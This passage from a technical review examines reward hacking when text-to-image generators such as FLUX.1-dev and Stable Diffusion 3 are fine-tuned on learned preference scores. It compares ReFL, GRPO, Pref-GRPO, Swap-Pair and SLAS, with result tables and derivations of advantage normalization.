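On larger generators, Kim and Sim tested only ReFL and DRTune, and the gains were modest. With SDXL, PickScore on the HPSv2 test prompts rose from 22.66 to 23.08 for ReFL and from 22.78 to 22.94 for DRTune. With Stable Diffusion 3, the largest gain was 0.08 on those prompts and 0.20 on DrawBench. A gain of 0.20 corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 55%. With FLUX.1-dev, no PickScore gain exceeded 0.08. Stable Diffusion 3 showed mild hacking, as ReFL and DRTune lowered its PickScore on the HPSv2 prompts from 22.40 to 22.37 and 22.33, respectively. RSA-FT brought both back to 22.41.

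The combination wasn't always best, either. When Kim and Sim varied $\rho_w$ with DRTune on Stable Diffusion 3, the best run scored 32.01 on HPSv2.1 and 22.48 on PickScore, compared with 31.86 and 22.41 for the full method. They also chose $\rho$ and $\rho_w$ using the test prompts, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new prompts.

Seventeen people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 fine-tuned with and without RSA-FT. Kim and Sim report that participants preferred the RSA-FT images in 57–65% of comparisons for appearance and 57–68% for the match to the prompt. The consistent preference is encouraging, but Kim and Sim consider the study too small for firm conclusions. It also left out the untuned generators, so the results can't be used to tell whether fine-tuning with RSA-FT improved on their images.

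### Stable biases and fine detail

Flattening can't remove a bias that extends over a broad region of the score surface. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus proportional to an image's colour saturation. All the neighbours of a saturated image are about equally saturated, so they get nearly the same bonus. The perturbed gradient therefore still favours more saturation.

Many known biases are broad in this way. Shen and colleagues list biases towards reddish tones in HPSv2, purple images in PickScore and overexposed areas in ImageReward. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic. When they trained on an aesthetic score, the model eventually produced nearly the same image every time, even with up to 95% of the scoring network's units randomly switched off.

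One alternative is to combine reward models with opposite biases. Yuan and colleagues averaged the choices of several reward models, and the resulting inpainted images fell between the vivid ones favoured by HPSv2 and the muted ones favoured by PickScore. Shen and colleagues object that this only trades one bias against another. Their own method, SRPO, scores the same image with two versions of the prompt, one with a desired term such as "realistic" added and one with an undesired term, and subtracts the second score from the first. For a CLIP-based reward model, the result is

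$$f(x)^{\top}(C_1 - C_2),$$

where $f(x)$ is the image vector and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two text vectors. Any bonus the image gets regardless of the wording cancels out, just as general appeal does in a CrossPair.

Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, and trained annotators rated the images for 500 prompts. The last three columns give the percentage of ratings that were "excellent".

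| Method | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

SRPO had by far the best ratings but did not raise the HPSv2.1 score. The comparison favours it somewhat, because its added terms targeted the realism that the annotators were rating. Still, a version without the subtraction reached only 3.9% overall, so the subtraction probably produced most of the improvement.

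Flattening could also remove real detail, because the size of a change doesn't reliably show whether people can see it. With pixel values from 0 to 1, moving every value in a 512-by-512 image by one brightness level produces a change of length 3.5. Changing every value in a 10-by-10-pixel eye by 0.2, which is easy to see, produces a change of the same length. A radius large enough to cover the invisible pattern would therefore also cover the change to the eye.

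Kim and Sim use a radius of 0.01. If they measure it on this scale, the perturbation moves each value by about 0.3% of a brightness level on average. A change this small is unlikely to erase visible detail, but it also can't undo an invisible pattern spread over the whole image. It can only reduce the influence of gradients that change over extremely short distances. With a radius of 0.1, DRTune's PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3 fell to 22.25, below its score without RSA-FT. Retraining a network to make it robust has a similar drawback. The robust CLIP models in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) were less accurate on ordinary images.

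### Does this apply to GRPO?

GRPO doesn't compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. It tries random variations, and the effects of small random changes on the score mostly cancel. The effects of faint noise left by the sampler also mostly cancel, unless the reward model responds to grain itself.

GRPO can still follow the gradient on average, as He and colleagues showed with their expansion for late denoising steps, but each group gives only a rough estimate of it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents a 512-by-512 image by 65,536 compressed values. If the score responds linearly to small random changes in these values, the direction estimated from 16 images has a cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{16/65{,}536}$, or 1/64, with the true gradient. A pattern that raises the score of just one image is therefore hard to find. A preference for glossy surfaces affects thousands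 of images in the same way, so its effect builds up over many groups.

GRPO should therefore be less likely than ReFL or DRaFT to exploit fragile patterns, but at least as likely to exploit stable biases. The annotators' ratings fit this prediction. DanceGRPO raised HPSv2.1 about as much as the gradient-based methods did, and its images were often too glossy, with pronounced edge highlights. Hong and colleagues found high-scoring visual artifacts with every type of reward they tested in reinforcement learning. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), which compares its method with Flow-GRPO, also reports that optimizing PickScore tends to reduce image quality.

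The choice of denoising steps may matter more than whether a method uses gradients. ReFL and DRaFT-LV train only late steps, where textures form. Shen and colleagues compared training on PickScore at the highest quarter of noise levels, the lowest quarter, and all levels. For each of 200 prompts, annotators viewed the three resulting images and marked the worst one if it was too smooth, too saturated or lacking in detail. They most often marked images from training at the lowest noise levels.

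Kim and Sim leave extending RSA-FT to methods like GRPO for future work, and suggest averaging scores over random perturbations instead of taking the minimum. GRPO would then score several slightly altered copies of each image. If the alterations are tiny, the average will usually be close to the original score, because the effects of random changes cancel out. To find the most damaging change, GRPO would need the reward model's gradient, but only to adjust the score, not to update the generator.

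## Fine-tuning on nearly equal scores with HPSv2 and UnifiedReward

Because GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, a tiny gap can have as much effect as a large one. Wang and colleagues, who introduced Pref-GRPO in August 2025, see this division as the underlying cause of reward hacking. They call a large advantage that comes from a negligible score gap an illusory advantage. Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates from pairwise judgements, and in their experiments it produced a much better generator. The improvement probably didn't come from removing illusory advantages, because GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation.

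### Oversaturated and dark images

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model generated eight images from the same starting noise in 25 denoising steps. One run used HPSv2 as the reward, a second used HPSv2 and CLIP together, and a third used UnifiedReward.

With HPSv2, the score rose sharply and kept rising even after the images became visibly oversaturated at about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the scores also rose quickly while the images drifted toward a dark style, but the damage took longer to appear. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation but didn't remove it.

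Wang and colleagues built UniGenBench to measure how well the tuned generators follow prompts. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five requirements, such as a hand gesture or a piece of text. Each generator makes four images per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model from Google, checks whether each image meets each requirement. The overall score is the average pass rate across ten categories. The table also gives GenEval accuracy and four learned scores, including LAION's aesthetic score, which rates an image's looks and ignores the prompt.

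| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 3.08 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |

Training on HPSv2 alone lowered both measures of prompt following. About a third of the drop on UniGenBench came from the style category, which fell from 83.9 to 75.2. A generator that uses vivid colours whatever style the prompt asks for would lose points in this category. Colour doesn't easily explain the other losses, such as the fall in GenEval counting accuracy from 71.6% to 62.8%.

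All four learned scores still rose. The 0.20 gain in PickScore corresponds to a predicted win rate of 55% for the tuned generator, so a developer looking only at these scores would have concluded that training had helped. The scores are not independent checks, because PickScore and ImageReward can reward the same stylistic features as HPSv2 even when accuracy falls.

Wang and colleagues don't say which checkpoint they scored. If it came from before step 160, the worst oversaturation had not yet appeared, and the learned scores might have fallen later. But assuming all the figures in a row come from the same checkpoint, prompt following had already declined by then, and none of the four scores reflected that decline.

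Training on an HPS model doesn't always do this much harm. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv2.1 for 200 steps, with a KL penalty ten times as strong as in Flow-GRPO's public configuration. GenEval accuracy barely changed, going from 67.0% to 67.3%. The generator, the length of training and the penalty all differ between the two experiments, so we can't tell which limited the damage.

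### What dividing by the standard deviation does

To see how the division enters the update, consider the GRPO objective just after the generator has drawn its images. The generator hasn't changed yet, so the probability ratio is 1 at every step and clipping has no effect. Without the KL penalty, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat A^i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c).$$

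Here $T$ is the number of denoising steps. Substituting the definition of the advantage, with $\bar R$ for the group's mean score and $\sigma_R$ for its standard deviation, gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\,g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R^i - \bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c).$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient that training would use without the division. The factor $1/\sigma_R$ grows as the scores get closer together.

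*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two groups of four CLIP scores. The scores are 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 in the first group, and 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 in the second. The gaps in the second group are a tenth as large, but both groups get advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. The factor $1/\sigma_R$, about 89 for the first group and 894 for the second, exactly offsets the difference in gaps.

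If these were raw HPSv2 scores, the Bradley–Terry formula with a multiplier of 100 would predict that people prefer the highest-scoring image to the lowest-scoring one 95% of the time in the first group and 57% of the time in the second.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the gaps in the second group may be noise. They also prove that the factor $1/\sigma_R$ makes the normalized advantage a biased estimate of the true advantage. The limited size of the group adds little to the problem, since for normally distributed scores the standard deviation measured from eight images is on average only 3.5% too low.

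The proof covers only the size of the advantages, so small gaps can still rank the images correctly, as can the small gaps from late denoising steps. The generator can learn from the second group if enough of each 0.001 gap reflects a difference in quality, but we can't determine that from the scores alone.

### Why the division matters across prompts

Within a group, every image has the same factor $1/\sigma_R$. The division therefore can't change which images the update favours, or how much one image counts relative to another. It changes how much each prompt counts, because a training step adds up the gradients for many prompts:

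$$\sum_c \frac{g_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $g_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the values of $g$ and $\sigma_R$ for prompt $c$. If $\sigma_c$ were the same for all prompts, the division would act like a change in the learning rate. It does more when some groups have clear differences in quality and others have almost none.

Suppose a reward model responds to both quality and colour saturation, which vary independently. In group A, differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of 0.010 to the scores, and differences in saturation contribute 0.001. In group B, the images are about equally good, so quality contributes only 0.0005, while saturation still contributes 0.001. The table shows the effect of being one standard deviation above the group's average in quality or in saturation.

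| Effect | Group A | Group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the score | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |
| Saturation, on the score | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Quality, on the advantage | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.44 |
| Saturation, on the advantage | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The division can turn a weak bias into a strong one. Across the two groups, it lowers the weight of quality relative to saturation from about 5:1 to about 1.5:1, because it makes group B count as much as group A, and saturation largely determines the ranking in group B.

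The bias must already exist, however, because noise would partly cancel across groups. Wang and colleagues observe that HPSv2 favours saturated colours, and they describe the division as magnifying such errors. This explanation is more convincing than one that treats the division as the root cause.

They also suggest that HPSv2 led to reward hacking sooner than UnifiedReward because its scores were even closer together. But the advantages in a group have a standard deviation of 1 under either reward model, so closer scores alone shouldn't speed up training. The difference could come from a stronger bias in HPSv2 or from ties, which are more common with UnifiedReward. When all eight images in a group tie, their advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the generator.

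### Win rates from pairwise judgements

Pref-GRPO leaves the generator's sampling and the GRPO update as they are and changes only the reward. For each group, a judge compares every possible pair of images. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\mathbb{1}\{x^i \succ x^j\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{x^i \succ x^j\}$ is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$, and 0 otherwise. Eight images form 28 pairs, and an image that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The judge is UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that writes out its reasoning before it names the better image.

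Wang and colleagues expect this to help because win rates spread out between 0 and 1 even when scores would be nearly equal. They also expect small errors in the scores to matter less, and note that people also find it easier to compare two similar images than to grade each one. To separate the effect of win rates from that of pairwise judgements, they ran an intermediate version that scored each image alone with UnifiedReward, compared the scores pair by pair and used the resulting win rates as rewards.

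| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 |
| Pairwise judgements (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 |

Pref-GRPO had the best result in every column. Its images showed neither the heavy saturation of the HPSv2 run nor the darkness of the UnifiedReward run. Its training reward also rose more gradually, although increases in a win rate and in a score are hard to compare. A win rate always averages one half within a group, so it can't show that the whole group has improved.

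The method still depends on the quality of the sampled images. Using 30 denoising steps gave about the same results as 25, but using 16 gave a UniGenBench score of 68.12 and a UnifiedReward score of only 3.12. This fits the finding that SDE sampling with fewer steps leaves more noise in the images. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised the UniGenBench score to 70.02 but lowered the UnifiedReward score to 3.18.

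Pairwise judging is slower because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Doubling the group to 16 images would raise the number from 28 to 120.

Wang and colleagues argue that occasional wrong judgements do little harm, and a simple calculation supports this for random errors. If 10% of the judgements flip at random, an expected win rate of $w$ becomes $0.1 + 0.8w$, so the images keep the same order on average. For eight images that the judge had ranked consistently, the win rates after the flips would still correlate at about 0.92 with the original ones. Systematic errors are more dangerous. A judge that always preferred the more saturated of two similar images would train the generator to saturate its images, as HPSv2 did.

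### Win rates still hide the size of the gap

Pref-GRPO normalizes win rates the same way as scores. If the judge ranks eight images consistently and without ties, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.327. The advantages are therefore always ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53, whether the best image is far better than the rest or almost identical to them. Wang and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their formulas.

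Converting the scores in the two groups from Sun and colleagues into win rates gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for both groups. After normalization, the advantages are again −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. Normalization removes the wider spread of the win rates, so the group with tiny gaps between scores still counts as much as the group with large ones.

Win rates even make the problem harder to fix, because they don't preserve the size of the gaps between scores. When training uses the scores directly, developers can remove or change the division so that groups with small gaps count for less, as several later methods do. Removing the division would not have this effect with win rates.

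In some groups, normalizing win rates enlarges small score gaps more than normalizing the scores themselves. Suppose seven images have HPSv2 scores from 0.280 to 0.286 in steps of 0.001, and the eighth scores 0.310. Normalized scores give the eighth image an advantage of 2.59 and the other seven advantages between −0.70 and −0.04. Normalized win rates give the eighth image 1.53 and spread the others from −1.53 to 1.09. With win rates, the score gap of 0.006 between the lowest and second-highest images produces a difference in advantage four times as large.

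Win rates could also help in the same example. If the eighth image scored so high because of a quirk of the reward model, such as a bias toward extreme saturation, win rates limit how strongly the update can favour it. With eight images, a normalized score can give an advantage of up to 2.65, while a normalized win rate from a consistent ranking can't exceed 1.53. This might explain why the dark style became less pronounced when Wang and colleagues turned UnifiedReward scores into win rates. The order of the images stayed the same, so any bias toward dark images remained, but an unusually dark image could no longer get such a large advantage.

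A real judge will sometimes be inconsistent. It may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which brings the win rates closer together. If it chose at random in every pair, their standard deviation would typically be about 0.19, rather than the 0.33 of a consistent judge. A narrow spread could therefore be a sign that the judge can't tell the images apart, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that information too.

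### Better judgements or even spacing

Pref-GRPO still produces illusory advantages, so its gains must come from something other than eliminating them. Win rates could help by spacing the advantages more evenly, or the judge could rank the images more accurately.

The intermediate version suggests that the spacing of scores accounts for a small part of the improvement. It turns UnifiedReward scores into win rates, which changes their spacing but keeps their order, and this raised UniGenBench by 0.70 points. Switching to pairwise judgements added another 5.14. On GenEval, the two gains were 0.85 and 2.40. Wang and colleagues report one result per method, so the smaller gains could also be chance variation between training runs.

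The categories in which Pref-GRPO improved most also suggest that better judgements contributed to its gains. Compared with training on UnifiedReward scores, it raised the pass rate from 34.4% to 47.1% for rendering text and from 32.1% to 44.1% for logical reasoning. The pass rate for world knowledge was already close to 90% and hardly changed. A judge that reasons about each image can detect a misspelled word or a reversed cause and effect, and changing only the spacing between scores would not help it detect these errors.

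UnifiedReward-Think is given two images instead of one, but it also reasons before answering and was trained differently, so any of these differences could explain its advantage. The gain on UniGenBench may also be inflated, because the training prompts came from the same automated process as the test prompts. On GenEval, which is independent of that process, Pref-GRPO's lead over training on UnifiedReward scores was 3.3 points, compared with 5.8 on UniGenBench.

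Chang and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using one judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, and changing only how they asked it to assess the images. For each method, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 200 steps with groups of eight images. They then generated images with the tuned and original generators from the same starting noise, and counted how often HPSv2.1 scored the tuned generator's image higher. The table also shows the rank correlation, measured before training, between each method's ranking of eight images and HPSv2.1's ranking.

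| How the judge assesses eight images | Rank correlation | Wins after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rates each image alone | 0.33 | 56.2% |
| Ranks all eight at once | 0.36 | 55.0% |
| Ranks all eight, averaged over eight orders | 0.39 | 62.1% |
| Compares pairs in one order, as in Pref-GRPO | 0.41 | 62.6% |
| Compares pairs in both orders and counts votes | 0.48 | 63.2% |
| Compares pairs in both orders and adds up the log-odds | 0.51 | 66.4% |

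When the same judge compared two images in one order, it scored 6.4 points higher than when it rated each image individually. The judge's training and general ability therefore can't explain the whole benefit of comparing images directly.

The second and third rows show that evenly spaced advantages are of little use if the order is wrong. Both methods turn the judge's answer into a ranking, so both space the advantages evenly. Ranking all eight images at once did no better than rating them individually, but averaging over eight orders raised the result by 7.1 points. A single ranking was unreliable. When Chang and colleagues shuffled the images, the judge's top choice changed in 62.5% of groups, and at least one image's advantage switched between positive and negative in 89% of groups.

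Both columns of the table use HPSv2.1 as the standard, so the results partly measure how far each method moved the generator toward images that HPSv2.1 scores highly. The methods rank in the same order on other measures, but the sizes of the differences vary. On ImageReward, the tuned generator's images won 55.9% of the time with individual ratings, 59.8% with pairs in one order and 61.9% with log-odds from both orders. GenEval accuracy was 68.0%, 68.3% and 69.1% respectively, compared with 67.0% for the original generator.

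Pref-GRPO's own reward did less well in this test. Chang and colleagues trained the same generator with the judge and code that Wang and colleagues had released, and got a win rate of 58.5%, compared with 57.4% for training on UnifiedReward's pointwise scores. With eight runs per method and a standard deviation of nearly six points between runs, a gap of 1.1 points could easily be chance. Training on the pointwise scores did slightly better on GenEval, with 68.7% against 68.5%.

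These runs suggest that the large lead over UnifiedReward scores depends on the training setup. They don't refute the results on FLUX.1-dev, because they were short and used a strong KL penalty and a different generator, so reward hacking had less chance to develop. A long run on FLUX.1-dev that used UnifiedReward-Think for both pointwise and pairwise judgements, with the same even spacing for both, would show how much of the lead comes from direct comparison.

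### The order in which the judge sees two images

A pairwise judge may favour an image because of its position, a problem that pointwise scores avoid. In the one-order runs with Qwen3-VL-8B, the image shown first won 62.5% of comparisons. Pref-GRPO's released code compares each pair once and always shows the lower-numbered image in the group first. When Chang and colleagues used this scheme, the reward averaged 0.625 for the first image in a group and 0.376 for the last.

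An image's number is unrelated to its content, so this preference adds noise to training and doesn't push the generator toward a particular kind of image. The error is still substantial. Position would account for about 6% of the variance in win rates even if the judge ranked every group consistently, which gives win rates their widest possible spread. The share would be larger if the judgements were less consistent.

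Similar images make the problem worse because they have less visible difference to outweigh the effect of position. Qwen3-VL-8B gave contradictory answers on 45% of pairs drawn from the three images people ranked highest for a prompt. Comparing pairs may still be more accurate than scoring images one at a time. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that another model, Qwen3.5-9B, had 58.9% agreement with human choices in one benchmark when it scored images individually, with ties excluded, and 66.1% in what was apparently a pairwise test.

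Showing each pair in both orders removes a constant preference for the first position. Counting each answer as a vote, however, produces a tie whenever the two answers conflict. Chang and colleagues instead add up the judge's log-odds:

$$m(x, y) = \ell_1(x, y) - \ell_1(y, x),$$

where $\ell_1(x, y)$ is the log-odds that the judge picks $x$ when it sees $x$ first and $y$ second. Suppose the judge's log-odds for A are 1.2 when A comes first, and its log-odds for B are 0.6 when B comes first. It picks the first image both times, so the votes tie. The sum is $1.2 - 0.6 = 0.6$, and A wins because the judge was more confident when it chose A.

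Their method, Swap-Pair, gives each image one point for every rival it beats and half a point for a tie. GRPO then normalizes these points as usual, so Swap-Pair doesn't preserve the size of the quality gaps either. It leads by 3.8 points over judging each pair in only one order because its verdicts on the same images are better. On Pref-GRPO's own judge, Swap-Pair raised the win rate from 58.5% to 60.7%, but this difference is also within the variation between runs.

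Swap-Pair's 56 comparisons nearly doubled the time per training step, from 43.6 seconds when the judge ranked all eight images at once to 81.2 seconds. More training did not make up for the less reliable single rankings. The generator trained on them had a win rate of 58.6% after 600 steps, while the one trained with Swap-Pair reached 66.4% after 200.

Comparing pairs also matched human ratings better than rating images individually did, but only when the judge saw each pair in both orders. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues had the judge pick the best of nine existing images for each prompt. They used human ratings to score its choices on a scale from 0% for picking at random to 100% for always picking the image people rated highest. The judge scored 31.0% with individual ratings, 30.7% with pairs in one order, and 38.0% with Swap-Pair, which uses both orders.

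Five raters also compared images from the tuned generators on 300 new prompts. Counting ties as half, they preferred the generator trained with Swap-Pair and Qwen3-VL-8B to the original in 62.0% of judgements, and to the one trained with Pref-GRPO's released reward in 56.8%. They preferred it to the generator trained with the same judge on pairs shown in only one order in 54.6% of judgements, with a 95% interval from 50.8% to 58.3%.

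## Giving small score gaps less weight in the update

Methods that use win rates still divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, so a group of nearly equal images counts as much as any other. Super-Linear Advantage Shaping (SLAS), which Sun and colleagues introduced in May 2026, drops that division and also makes advantages grow faster than score gaps. In their experiments, generators trained with SLAS followed prompts better than those trained with DanceGRPO. The method assumes that small gaps are mostly noise and large gaps mostly reflect real differences, which may not be true of a biased reward model.

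### How the division distorts the advantage

An image's true advantage is its expected score minus the average expected score of the generator's images for the same prompt. Sun and colleagues allow the scores to be random. In case $j$, which occurs with probability $p_j$, the image scores $r_j$, while the generator's images average $\eta_j$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_j$. Their Proposition 1 states that for large groups, GRPO's normalized advantage is on average

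$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A] = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sigma_j+\varepsilon}\;p_j\,(r_j-\eta_j),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without the factor $1/(\sigma_j+\varepsilon)$, the sum would equal the true advantage, and $(G-1)/G$ would only shrink it slightly. The factor gives extra weight to the cases in which the scores lie closest together.

A CLIP-based reward model always gives the same image the same score, so the sum has only one term. The distortion therefore appears only when training adds up the updates for different prompts.

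### Advantages that grow faster than the gaps

Sun and colleagues then work out the best update without the division. They look for the small change $\delta\pi$ in the generator's probabilities that raises the expected score the most, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the current generator $\pi_0$. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about half the integral of $(\delta\pi)^2/\pi_0$. With this penalty, the best change is

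$$\delta\pi \propto \pi_0\,A.$$

This update is linear in the advantage $A$, so a gap of 0.001 has a tenth of the effect of a gap of 0.01. Sun and colleagues consider that too much if the smaller gap is noise. They divide the penalty by $|A|^\gamma$, which makes it cheaper to change the probability of images with large advantages. The best change is then proportional to $\pi_0\,\mathrm{sign}(A)\,|A|^{1+\gamma}$, and the advantage used in training becomes

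$$\tilde A^i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \Delta r_i = R^i - \mathrm{mean}(R^1,\dots,R^G).$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the linear update, and setting it to 1 squares each gap while keeping its sign. The modified penalty is based on the assumption that large gaps are more trustworthy, so the derivation is not evidence that they are.

Without division, the size of the update would depend on the reward model's scale. Multiplying PickScore by 100 would make the advantages 100 times larger with $\gamma = 0$ and 10,000 times larger with $\gamma = 1$. SLAS therefore divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which contains images for many prompts. *Reward Score Matching* explains that dividing by a scale term makes gradients from different reward functions more comparable.

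According to *CANDOR* (2026), the Flow-GRPO code already subtracts each group's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the batch. Experiments that kept this default would not have given every group equal weight, even if the formula in their papers uses the group's own standard deviation.

The two groups of four CLIP scores used earlier run from 0.360 to 0.390 in steps of 0.01 and from 0.366 to 0.369 in steps of 0.001. As one batch, they have a standard deviation of 0.0088. The table shows the advantage of the highest-scoring image in each group when the scaling comes before the exponent.

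| Rule | Group with large gaps | Group with small gaps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by each group's standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 1.71 | 0.17 | 10 |
| SLAS, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 2.23 | 0.071 | 32 |
| SLAS, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.91 | 0.029 | 100 |

The exponent also changes the weights within a group. The best image's advantage is three times the second-best's under the linear rule and nine times with $\gamma = 1$.

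To keep an update from moving the generator too far, Sun and colleagues require that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta r|^{2(1+\gamma)}\big] \le \frac{2\zeta}{\tau^2\,\lambda_{\max}\,G_{\max}}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the largest divergence allowed per update, $\tau$ is the step size, $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how fast the divergence grows as the weights change, and $G_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the squared size of the gradient. They derive an upper limit on $\gamma$ from this condition, but that limit makes sense only if some gaps exceed 1. Raw CLIP and HPSv2 gaps are far smaller than 1, so a larger exponent $\gamma$ shrinks them and can make the update too weak. After batch-level scaling, many gaps are near or above 1, and a large $\gamma$ can make the update too strong.

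### Results against DanceGRPO

Sun and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, using public prompts from the HPSv2 training data. They tested prompt following with GenEval and UniGenBench++, an extended version of UniGenBench with short and long prompts.

| Generator and test | Untuned | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
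| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

On FLUX.1-dev, SLAS mostly avoided damage that DanceGRPO caused. It gained only 0.01 over the untuned generator on GenEval and lost 0.90 points on long prompts. Sun and colleagues attribute that loss to the short training prompts. DanceGRPO may also have done unusually badly in this setup. When Wang and colleagues trained the same generator on HPSv2 and CLIP for their Pref-GRPO paper, GenEval accuracy rose by about two points.

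SLAS avoided only some of the drops in pass rate seen with DanceGRPO. With short prompts, the pass rate for style fell from 86.2% before training to 76.3% with DanceGRPO and 82.3% with SLAS. For text rendering, it fell from 37.6% to 28.2% with both methods. SLAS had the highest pass rate for logical reasoning, at 41.1%, compared with 37.6% for DanceGRPO and 27.5% before training.

These comparisons change the batch-level scaling and the exponent $\gamma$ together, so the gain might come entirely from the scaling. A run with the same scaling and $\gamma = 0$ would show what the exponent adds, and runs with several larger values of $\gamma$ would show how sensitive the method is to it.

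Wang and colleagues had already argued that remedies of this kind, which shrink or clip advantages, can only dampen the update, because training still optimizes for unreliable increases in the score. If SLAS only slowed training, its rewards should have risen more slowly than DanceGRPO's, but its HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores both ended higher, and the generator also followed prompts better.

SLAS shrinks some advantages more than others, which changes how much each prompt contributes to the combined update and therefore the update's direction. The objection would be right if SLAS shrank all advantages equally. The order of the images in a group stays the same, however, so if a reward model ranks the most saturated image first, that image still gets the largest advantage.

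### When the largest gaps are wrong

Two pairs of images that Hong and colleagues scored with the reward model HPSv2 show how the premise can fail. HPSv2 preferred the flawed image in both pairs, by 0.0015 for the wooden table and fabric hat and by 0.0193 for the bird and scissors. The bird and scissors error counts 13 times as much as the other under the linear rule, and 166 times as much with $\gamma = 1$.

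The effect on a whole batch depends on where the bias is strongest. In the earlier example, quality and saturation affected the scores in both groups, A and B, but saturation dominated only in B, where the gaps were small. A second example keeps A and replaces B with group C, where some images are heavily saturated, so saturation contributes a standard deviation of 0.020 to the scores and quality contributes 0.005. The table shows the weight of quality relative to saturation in the combined update, assuming normally distributed scores.

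| Groups | Divide by each group's standard deviation | Linear | SLAS, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (saturation dominates the small gaps) | 1.5 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| A and C (saturation dominates the large gaps) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

SLAS is the best of the three rules in the first row and the worst in the second. A similar problem can arise within a group. In the discussion of win rates, seven of the eight HPSv2 scores were between 0.280 and 0.286, and one was 0.310. That outlier accounts for 22% of the group's total absolute advantage with win rates, 50% with the linear rule and 84% with SLAS at $\gamma = 1$. The large share under SLAS is useful if the image is much better than the rest, but harmful if its high score comes from a quirk of the reward model.

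Real improvements can also produce small score gaps. Correcting one finger may raise the score by less than changing the lighting, and changes at late denoising steps usually produce small gaps whether or not they help. SLAS would give such improvements little weight.

### Dropping the division alone

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested removing the division without adding an exponent. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty, either to render text correctly or to pass GenEval, and used preference scores only to check the images.

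| Training reward | Division | Training score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | – | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.93 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 8.11 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.92 | 22.05 | 0.68 | 8.32 |
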